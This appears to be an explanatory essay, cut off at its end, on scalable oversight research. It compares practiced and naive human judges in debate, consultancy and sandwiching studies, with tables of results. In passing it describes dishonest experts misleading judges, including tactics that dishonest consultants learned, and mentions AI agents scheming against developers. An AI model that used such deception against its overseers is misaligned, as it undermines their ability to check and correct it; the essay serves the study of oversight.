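# Practiced and Naive Judges as Stand-Ins for Future Overseers of Superhuman AI

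## How oversight studies use human judges, and what practice means

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose answers they could not check unaided. The need for it arises from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training technique in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which also uses the name "amplified oversight", explains that once a model surpasses its supervisors, their feedback becomes unreliable and can reward behaviour that only looks correct. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us "on most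 skills relevant to the task at hand".

Researchers test oversight methods on volunteers and paid participants. These participants, called judges, read arguments or advice from a better-informed person or AI system and decide which answer is right. Researchers use the judges' performance to draw conclusions about future overseers, who will evaluate the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, as a job or to produce training data. Some studies use practiced judges, who have done many similar sessions and usually learned the correct answers after each one. Others use naive judges, who have no practice at the task and often do it only once.

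### Why studies need stand-ins

Nobody can yet recruit real overseers and watch them work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. (A protocol is the set of rules for an oversight method: who speaks, in what order, and what the judge may see and ask.)

The available AI systems also limit these studies. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system yet exceeded human abilities across the board. Systems have since exceeded them in particular fields, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Such results are hard to use in an experiment, because the experimenter can score a judge only by knowing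 the ground truth, the correct answer that the judge doesn't have. When an AI system has gone beyond what any human knows, the experimenter doesn't have that answer either.

In an oversight study, the judge stands in for the future overseer. A person or current AI model with information the judge lacks stands in for the superhuman system, and questions with known answers stand in for questions nobody can check.

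In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described a good substitute question. The wrong answer has to be plausible. The judge has to be able to check some facts, but a complete proof of the right answer should be too long for the session, since otherwise there would be nothing to argue about. Irving and Askell also wanted sessions free of tells, the habits or weaknesses that give away a false answer without the judge having to assess the argument. They proposed having people play the AI system, but people who lie may hesitate, look away or need extra time to invent something, and an AI system might do none of these things.

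### Sandwiching

The usual experimental design is sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from specialists or anything specialists have written. Specialists take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

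Bowman and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a great deal of medical research, along with plenty of outdated and debunked material. People with no clinical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. If they fail, the researchers change the method and repeat the whole cycle. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, when no specialist can check their work.

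In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they did not need specialists to grade responses, and they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. Both changes make an experiment much cheaper but limit what it can show, since real oversight will often involve open-ended work.

Researchers put the judge at a disadvantage in several ways. Bowman and colleagues used specialised exam questions for one group and, for another, stories of about 5,000 words with a five-minute limit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about and relied on a strong model to be better informed than the participants. Other studies use information asymmetry,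 in which the experts can read a text and the judge sees only what they quote from it. This lets the experimenter control who knows what, but it tests only one kind of superiority, and a future system might also reason or persuade better than its overseer.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it for AI safety in 2018. They hoped that each side would refute the other's false claims, so that honesty would be the winning strategy as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

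In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which in most studies is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one adviser who may be trying to mislead them.

Suppose a judge has to say why Marta, a ship's cook in a story the judge has not read, throws the captain's compass overboard. Either she wanted to keep the ship away from a port where the police were waiting for her, or she thought the compass was faulty. Two debaters who have read the story each argue for one answer. The first, arguing that she thought the compass was faulty, quotes Marta complaining about the needle. The second, arguing that she was avoiding the police, quotes a letter warning her not to land. The judge asks whether anyone else noticed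 a fault. The first debater quotes the ship's mate agreeing that the needle was off, and the second quotes the mate admitting that he never looked at it and took Marta's word. The judge gives the police explanation a probability of 80% and ends the session, and the experimenter reveals that it was the right answer.

In a consultancy, the judge would have met only one of these experts. If that expert had been defending the faulty compass, nobody would have volunteered the mate's admission, and the judge would have had to think to ask for it.

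Michael and colleagues ran sessions much like this one, on science fiction stories. Their software marked genuine quotations, so that the judge had some firm evidence, and showed both opening statements at the same time, so that slow writing would not expose the liar. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a single debater, which kept the amount of text equal. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instead used AI models as the experts and fixed the length at three rounds. In their basic version of debate, the judge only reads. In interactive debate, the judge can also comment and ask questions after each round.

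### Four things that "experienced" can mean

The people who serve as judges differ even more than the protocols do.

| Study | What the judge lacks | Judges | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Specialist knowledge, or time to read a long story | Ten workers hired through a data-labelling firm, two of them later excluded | 100 questions each with the model's help, with the correct answer shown after each |
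| Michael and colleagues | The story | 19 university employees, 15 of them with a background in competitive debating | Repeated sessions over several months, with the correct answer shown after each |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 21 paid annotators, chosen from 30 | A training phase and a test phase before the main study |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of little-known scientific topics | 507 non-experts across five experiments | One session each |
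| Liu and colleagues | The detective story | 369 people from an online recruitment platform | One practice round with feedback, then one debate |

Calling the judges in the second and third rows "experienced" is ambiguous, because the word can refer to four different things, and a judge may have any of them without the others.

Repetition is the number of sessions a judge has done. The 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues completed 413 sessions, or about 22 each if they shared the judging evenly. Carro and colleagues instead gave each participant a single debate, so that nothing a person picked up in one debate could affect their verdict on another.

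Repetition often comes with feedback on correct answers, but a person could judge a thousand debates and never find out which verdicts were wrong. Michael and colleagues told judges the answer after every session because they wanted to see people at their most effective and had limited time to get them there. They acknowledged that a debate system in real use might not be able to provide this feedback. Bowman and colleagues did the same so that participants could see which of their strategies worked and would try more of them, but called it a "compromise" with no counterpart in a setting where the supervisors are truly uncertain.

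Selection for ability changes who does the judging without requiring anyone to learn anything. Khan and colleagues kept the annotators who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They deliberately did not select for correct answers because they wanted methods that work without an answer key. Bowman and colleagues also selected by ability, but they removed the two best unaided performers. One seemed unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, so the model had too little to offer them for a sandwiching experiment, which requires the model to be more capable than the unaided participants.

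Some judges also bring skills from elsewhere. In the study by Michael and colleagues, twelve participants were on New York University's debate team and had competed for at least a year, and another had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. These people already had experience weighing arguments when they began their first session. In the compass debate, such a judge might quickly notice that the mate's evidence was second-hand. Liu and colleagues ask participants about their background in debating and detective puzzles, which is sensible because people with no practice at the task can still differ widely in relevant experience.

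These distinctions matter when comparing studies. A university debater on their twentieth session, with feedback after each one, differs from a one-off online participant in at least three of the four respects. If the debater does better, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference was responsible. Irving and Askell, in their list of open questions, ask separately how well people judge by default, whether there are reliable ways to pick out good judges, whether training improves judging, and whether the ability carries over across domains.

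Practice at judging is different from knowledge of the subject, which judges in these studies must not have. A judge who had read the story about Marta could answer without listening to anyone. Irving and Askell stress that ability as a judge differs from knowledge, and suggest that skill at evaluating arguments could transfer to new fields even where expertise does not.

Michael and colleagues warn that people who judge many questions on one topic learn about that topic. After enough sessions, they may no longer count as non-experts. Fiction avoids this problem because each new story is unfamiliar even to a practiced judge, provided that nobody judges two questions about the same story. Their study enforced that rule. A study of medical or legal questions would need a steady supply of new topics to keep its practiced judges from gradually becoming specialists.

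### Whom the judge might represent

"Overseer" is a loose term, and it could cover at least five kinds of supervisor with quite different experience.

Paid raters are the closest to current practice. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people, who would together complete millions of short tasks, including debates. Such a rater could get a lot of repetition but very little feedback on questions without known answers.

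Specialist staff at an AI laboratory would face fewer and harder cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Current protocols assume that one person can judge each such piece of a larger problem clearly and correctly. The paper argues that this assumption is doubtful because experts are likely to disagree about some of the pieces.

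Outside auditors might audit a particular system only occasionally and rely on skill from earlier audits. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), whose title refers to court judges, explains that the European Union's AI Act already requires institutions that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Rules like this are one reason to expect that overseers will be professionals.

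Ordinary users oversee AI in a weaker sense whenever they decide whether to believe an answer. Liu and colleagues discuss showing users competing arguments from AI models, which would make members of the public judges without any preparation.

The last possibility is an AI judge trained on human verdicts. Michael and colleagues sketch a process in which skilled people judge many debates with continuous feedback, and a developer trains an AI judge on the results. AI debaters then train against that judge, while people keep correcting it as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a way to produce the reward signal for training when the supervisor is weaker than the system. With an AI judge, humans never see most of the debates, so the outcome depends on whose verdicts the AI judge learned to reproduce.

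### The question, and two meanings of "naive judge"

A study can measure how often today's judges are right about today's systems on questions with known answers, but developers and regulators need to know how often a particular kind of overseer would be right about a stronger system on questions that nobody can check. The question about practice is therefore whether, for a given kind of overseer and a given protocol, the accuracy of practiced judges or of naive judges is the better estimate of the overseer's accuracy. A less ambitious study could ask only which of two protocols would serve the overseer better, and the judges' results might rank the protocols correctly even if their accuracy is a poor estimate of the overseer's.

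The term "naive judge" has two meanings in the original papers. In discussions of practice, it means a judge who has had none. Khan and colleagues use it for a judge who sees the question and the possible answers but no arguments from any expert, which shows how well someone would do with only guesswork and background knowledge. "No-assistance baseline" is a clearer name for that condition. Their usage doesn't depend on experience, so even a veteran of a hundred debates counts as naive when answering a question without reading any arguments.

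## The case for practiced judges

People who oversee superhuman AI systems for a living will probably have had some preparation, and after a few weeks they will have had a lot of practice. An experiment on people who have never judged a debate may therefore test the wrong people. Irving and Askell stated this view most fully in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

### Judges as part of the design

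Irving and Askell write that most social science tries to understand how people behave in everyday life, so any difference between the laboratory and everyday life weakens the result. For example, a psychologist studying how easily people fall for misleading graphs shouldn't begin by giving the participants a course on them.

A developer building an oversight system instead wants the best judgments people can give. Irving and Askell call this engineering rather than science. The developer can change the people as well as the rules: "If judges need training to perform well, we can provide that training." The developer can also stop using people who still give poor answers after training, provided the selection doesn't introduce a bias of its own. Training can also teach judges to recognise questions they can't settle, so that the developer can stop the AI system from pretending to answer them.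 Someone still has to check that the training worked, but on this view the people to measure are the trained judges.

The argument is stronger when the judges' verdicts are used to train the AI system, because the system will adapt to whoever is judging. Irving and Askell point out that a person picked at random might accept a convincing fallacy, and an AI system trained on that person's verdicts would learn to use it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly lists limited human attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training data, and includes the question of how to design evaluation procedures that reduce their effect.

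### Superjudges and the threshold

Irving and Askell use "superforecasters" as their model for what training might achieve. These amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and they improved with practice. Irving and Askell hope that similar research could produce "superjudges". A developer could look for people who already judge well, train others, or combine several judges into a team. In a project with thousands of judges, some might review their peers' reasoning, and the better ones might get more weight or a supervisory role.

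Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow an argument that they could never have invented, can check a fact once an honest debater has shown them where to look, and may correct a bias when a debater points it out. A weak judge accepts whatever agrees with their bias and ignores explanations of why a source is misleading, so the debater who best exploits these weaknesses wins. On this model, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

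Majority voting has a threshold of this kind at 50% accuracy. If eleven people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Training that raised each person's accuracy from just below 50% to just above it would therefore change majority voting from harmful to useful.

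Nobody has shown that debate has such a threshold. Irving and Askell say in a note that the model is "only intuition". The range of abilities between clear failure and clear success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They also say it is unclear whether people are above or below the threshold.

Some results from 2026 suggest that debate can help ordinary people judge more accurately without any training. The unpracticed participants in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were right 41.3% of the time before they read a debate, which is worse than guessing, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Their starting accuracy was low partly because of the design, in which about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The experiments also suggest that starting accuracy is a poor predictor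 of which judges benefit from debate. Two AI judges began at about 85%, and debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

If debate works only when judges have a certain level of skill, and trained people reach that level but novices don't, a study of novices would show debate failing, and developers might abandon a method that would have worked for the real overseers. Conversely, a study of trained judges would be falsely reassuring if developers later gave the job to untrained people.

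### Overseers as professionals

Defenders of practiced judges need a reason to think future overseers will be professionals. One reason is that the European rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems call for overseers to be competent and trained.

The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These pledges support the claim that overseers will be professionals. The evaluators would presumably examine AI systems as their main work, so they would soon have plenty of repetition, but they might get much less feedback. If an evaluator concludes that a system isn't hiding a dangerous capability, it could be years before anyone finds out whether that was correct, if anyone ever does. A commitment to outside evaluators is also not a commitment to debate or any other protocol,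 and the pledges are little evidence of how evaluators will learn to judge.

Professional judges would at least understand the task, which can't be assumed of someone who does it only once. Liu and colleagues classified 242 written explanations from participants who had judged a debate about a detective story. In 46 of them, the judge seemed to be looking for clues that were not in the story. A separate classification of the judges' reasons found 17 explanations that relied on a hunch or stated no basis. All of these participants had done a practice round. A few days of work would probably clear up a judge's misunderstanding of the task, even if it didn't improve their reasoning.

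### The New York University experiment

Michael and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with practiced judges at New York University between February and August 2023. Its AI debater was GPT-4, so the results for AI debaters come from a system that newer ones have long since surpassed.

The 19 participants included six members of the research team and 12 university debaters, and all served as both debaters and judges. A judge could therefore know from experience what it was like to defend a false answer.

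The questions were deliberately difficult. People with unlimited time to read the story had answered them correctly, but most people given 45 seconds had not. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges had almost nothing else to go on, and in 91% of debates their initial estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

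After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The final score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives the correct answer 80% scores −0.42, but if the 80% was on the wrong answer, the score is −2.42. Putting 99% on the wrong answer after two continuations costs the judge 6.74 points.

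Because the score is logarithmic, judges can expect to score highest when they report what they really believe. Leaving aside the deduction for length, a judge who believes that one answer is 80% likely can expect a score of −0.72 for saying 80%, −0.85 for saying 60%, and −1.34 for saying 99%. Michael and colleagues prove that, in general, misreporting lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the judge's real beliefs and the stated ones. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

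Judges lose 0.05 points for each additional round because debaters with unlimited time could eventually quote the whole story, which would remove the judge's disadvantage. The deduction is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should continue for another round even if they expect their confidence to rise by only two percentage points. Participants received an hourly wage regardless of their score, but leaderboards ranked them by their average. For someone learning to judge, the score is more informative than "right" or "wrong" because it also shows how many points they lost to overconfidence.

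The 413 sessions covered four conditions.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained narrowly significant when the researchers accounted for differences between judges. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score in human consultancy was below −1, so the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and ending the session. With AI experts, debate and consultancy did not clearly differ. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful evidence and at defending false answers.

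An accuracy of 84% is close to the most anyone could have achieved. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer, and Michael and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 92.5%. The top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of their human debates, and the best two were right in all 36 of theirs combined. These two are the closest in the study to superjudges, but luck may have helped them. If they judged 18 debates each, a person with a true accuracy of 84% would have about a one in 23 chance of a perfect record, and the researchers picked the best two from a larger group.

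The experiment shows how well a practiced and partly hand-picked group can judge, but it doesn't show that practice made them good, because every judge received the same feedback and there was no group of beginners for comparison. Practice was also uneven across the conditions. The team introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, when many participants already had considerable experience judging human debates.

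### Why the judges always learned the answer

Michael and colleagues revealed the answer after each session because they wanted to get as close as they could to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant could do better by changing only their own strategy. The case for debate rests on what happens when everyone plays well, and early sessions between beginners are poor evidence of that. The judge is making mistakes that they may soon stop making, and the dishonest debater hasn't yet found the most effective lies. Immediate feedback helps everyone adjust within a few hundred sessions.

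The group also met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. Much of the resulting advice concerned consultancy. Judges learned to press for a lot of evidence, ask for the lines around a quotation, and put the opposing version of events to the consultant. In the example of Marta and the compass, a judge facing only the dishonest expert could ask for the lines around the mate's remark and might find the mate's admission that he had never looked at the needle. The meetings also produced advice for dishonest consultants, who could claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer or appear to cooperate to calm a suspicious judge. A separate list gave tips for dealing with AI debaters.

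Giving only one side practice would have been misleading. Irving and Askell had warned that people may be worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they lack practice or dislike lying, and that honest debaters would then win for the wrong reason. Michael and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their experiment, since their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon.

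Their caveat that real overseers may get no such feedback is a serious problem for the whole case. The usual answer is to give overseers feedback beforehand, on questions with known answers, before they move on to questions without them. Bowman, a co-author of the experiment, proposes in the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that human judges learn whether their answers are correct "in a training domain". Michael and colleagues likewise recommend calibration training, which teaches people to match their confidence to how often they are right. Such training helps only if the skill carries over to new questions and stronger systems.

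### Whether the mistakes are trainable

Michael and colleagues also examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

| Cause | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
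| Dishonest expert played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge ended the session after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge changed their mind and stopped immediately | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

Michael and colleagues conclude that training judges more or using stronger debaters should reduce the most common errors in debate. This is plausible for several of the errors in the table. Judges can learn to read more carefully so that they don't overlook clear arguments, and to wait for the reply instead of stopping after one round. Missing evidence in consultancy looks harder to fix with training, because there is no opposing debater to supply it. The researchers expect that problem to get worse as experts become better at hiding things.

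These percentages fit a total of only about 24 wrong debates, which would make the 38% nine debates and the 25% six. The judges who made these mistakes had already had practice. They were mostly experienced debaters, they learned the answer after every session, and they lost points for being wrong. If inattention persisted under those conditions, more practice of the same kind might not remove it. The study doesn't show whether it would, because the table doesn't separate mistakes in a judge's first sessions from mistakes in later ones.

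Some of the errors may be correctable without training. For judges who stop too early, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one or after a change of mind, or rewarding correct answers more heavily. The extra round would work just as well for a complete beginner. Irving and Askell had a similar experience in an informal debate about computer science, in which a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't correct the misunderstanding because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the organisers let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. The remedy was a change to the rules, although the evidence for it is only one debate on a different question.

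Overconfidence may be harder to fix with practice. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time, even though the scoring rule severely penalized confident mistakes. Michael and colleagues say that judges may need more training to correct this. Bowman was less hopeful about quick improvements, noting that the experiment had taken many months of intensive work and that there might be few easy gains left on these questions. He ends his slides by asking whether human judging has important blind spots "that we won't be able to train out".

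### Preparation in the confirmation-bias study

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) prepared judges in several ways, but did not give them the full practice with feedback that the New York judges had. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In both studies, the judges knew that an AI system was usually right, and they had to decide when to believe it.

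The first study had 192 participants from an online recruitment platform. Each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right on exactly three of the four. They first completed a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes and taught strategies that had seemed to help participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment: asking the model for specific facts before asking for the answer, presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question, and asking for detailed reasoning. The researchers replaced anyone who rushed or failed too many comprehension questions.

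Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. But the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Some participants did use the strategies well. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong, and in 40 of these they had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both. In other conversations, they talked themselves out of correct answers or accepted false ones.

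For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a miniature version of the task and seemed to them committed and cooperative. This prepared participants more thoroughly and also selected among them. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also received AI-generated suggestions about what to check. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

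Neither study can show whether preparation raised accuracy, because everyone within a study had the same preparation. Accuracy was higher in the second study, but that isn't evidence that preparation helped, since the model, the time allowed and the access to the internet had also changed. The results do show that neither a short course in questioning strategies nor a trial run followed by 48 questions was enough to make people more accurate than the AI system they were checking. A defender of practiced judges can reply that the judges mainly lacked feedback. The procedure described in the paper doesn't include telling judges after each question whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that they trusted the AI too much. They were also assessing a single AI adviser, and most never saw an opposing argument. In the first study, participants who read arguments for both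 answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, judges who received feedback did better working with the model than either people or the model did alone. This result may not show that practice improves judgment. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy takes very little skill at judging arguments, and it works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

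In the second study, ten people researched the same 48 questions with no AI help. They averaged 73%, like everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The group is small, but the spread supports the idea that some people are much better than others at finding the truth in an unfamiliar field. This is better evidence for selecting judges than for training them, and good judges may be hard to recognise in advance. In the first study, numeracy scores correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.25), and scores on a test of the ability to resist tempting wrong answers did not predict it at all.

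## The case for naive judges

The case for naive judges starts from a lack of feedback, since overseers of superhuman AI systems may never learn which of their verdicts were wrong. No essay seems to argue for naive judges at as much length as Irving and Askell argued for trained ones. Bowman and colleagues describe the feedback problem in print, and Carro and colleagues briefly explain why they use each judge only once. Two more arguments are reconstructions from how researchers design their studies: naive judges are cheap enough for large samples, and their accuracy may be a conservative estimate of what overseers will achieve.

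### Feedback that overseers won't have

Bowman and colleagues regarded showing participants the correct answers as a compromise. They wrote that it removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. Judges who see the answers can tell from their scores whether they are improving. An overseer who can't check their judgments this way could repeat the same mistake for years while growing more confident.

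The feedback may not have made much difference in that experiment. Five of the eight participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was 0.7%. But each half had only 50 questions per person, so chance alone could have moved the average by about six points in either direction. The result therefore doesn't show whether participants learned anything useful. They picked up some habits, such as trusting the model's facts and distrusting its arithmetic, but these were partly specific to one 2022 model.

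This argument counts more against feedback than against practice. The closest stand-in for an overseer who has repeated a task many times without feedback would be a judge who has done the same, and that judge isn't naive. For later studies, Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practice on a different task so that they would get no feedback on the scored one. Defenders of practiced judges usually give the same answer.

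### One session per judge

Using each judge only once also prevents one session from affecting the next. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about COVID-19. They collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and report averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per participant. GPT-4o played the experts throughout.

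By the eighth debate, a judge in such a study has read many of GPT-4o's arguments and a fair amount about COVID-19. A judge who has just read a debate about cloth masks knows more when judging the next claim about masks. They may also have noticed how GPT-4o writes when it defends something false, or become suspicious of every consultant after one fooled them. Carro and colleagues avoided this "cross-debate contamination" by using single sessions.

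Single sessions also make the statistics simpler. Verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, so 448 verdicts from 68 people contain less information than 448 verdicts from 448 people. If verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, and each judge gave an average of 6.6, the 448 verdicts would be about as informative as 287 independent ones. Researchers can account for this in their analysis, but they can't recover the lost precision.

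### The experiments by Carro and colleagues

The largest single-session study, by Carro and colleagues, collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. Participants first chose between two general statements about an unfamiliar topic, for example that people have built aircraft capable of supersonic flight, or that they have not managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

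Participants assigned to the debate condition then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with at most 100 words per turn. After an attention check, they answered again. Measuring beliefs first matters in this design because there are no other sessions to compare a person's verdict with. Each of the ten topics had ten specific questions. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialists verified them.

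| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
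| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

In the main debate result, 19 of 92 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 moved the other way. Of the 80 people in consultancy, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it. Consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

The 16-point gain may overstate the benefit of debate. The 92 judges began about ten points below the other individual groups, so some of their improvement could be a return to the average. Two other groups also read a debate about their question before going on to a discussion. They gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than it appears in the table. Judges who read a debate finished nine points ahead of those who spoke to a consultant, but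 a simple test on groups of this size gives a p-value of about 0.24. Comparing changes in score instead of final scores favours debate more clearly, but the debate group had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues simulated the voting. They took people who had separately read the same debate, put them into 72 groups of three afterwards, and worked out what each group would have decided. The weighted version gave more weight to judges who were more confident after the debate. The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% compares weighted votes before and after the debate, so it measures the debate's effect on groups rather than the advantage of voting over individual judgment. Voting itself adds less. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict will be right 64.8% of the time.

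Real discussion among judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards. Their confidence, however, rose by about five points. This suggests collecting verdicts separately when using large numbers of unpracticed overseers.

The AI judges did not show the same pattern. With no assigned beliefs, five commercial models started between 85% and 93% accuracy, and debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2. Three small open-source models all got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to about 50%, close to that of the human judges. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but barely changed the others' accuracy.

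Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the model judges had probably already learned the relevant facts in training. An AI model would be an even cheaper stand-in than a person with no practice, but it would have been misleading on these questions.

The human results show that people can benefit from reading a debate without any practice. They don't show that practice is useless or harmful, because every participant was unpracticed. After twenty sessions, people might have reached 75% on the same debates, or they might have stayed at 58%. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to practice first and then give everyone the same new debates. Keeping earlier sessions from affecting later ones makes for a cleaner measurement, but what a researcher calls contamination might be the learning that an overseer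 needs.

### Cost and sample size

Experiments with practiced judges are slow. The New York University experiment took about seven months to complete 413 sessions. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online, and average pay in the five experiments ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour.

Large samples matter because the differences between oversight methods are often small. Suppose that judges are right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, as the New York results suggest. A study would need about 260 independent verdicts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Michael and colleagues had 154 for debate and 96 for consultancy, so they were somewhat lucky to find a significant result if the true difference was ten points. A difference of that size takes more verdicts to detect when accuracy is near 50%. Distinguishing 50% from 60% would require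 about 385 per method.

By that standard, the groups of 92 and 80 in the study by Carro and colleagues are too small for a reliable comparison of debate with consultancy. Before recruiting, the researchers calculated that 200 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. They recruited far more and divided them among five conditions. Naive judges make a large study affordable, but individual comparisons within it can still be too small. Rahman and colleagues had enough sessions only because they used the same people repeatedly. They found final accuracy of 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

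The number of people matters separately from the number of sessions. If two of the 19 New York participants were exceptional, they could noticeably change the average, and more sessions with the same 19 people wouldn't correct that. A sample of several hundred is less sensitive to a few unusual judges. It also lets researchers compare groups, such as people who start with true beliefs about a topic and people who start with false ones.

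Cheap recruitment has its own problems. Carro and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their participants for failing the attention check or finishing too quickly. This is reasonable, since an overseer who worked that way would presumably be fired. But the remaining judges, though untrained, are a selected group.

### Accuracy as a lower bound

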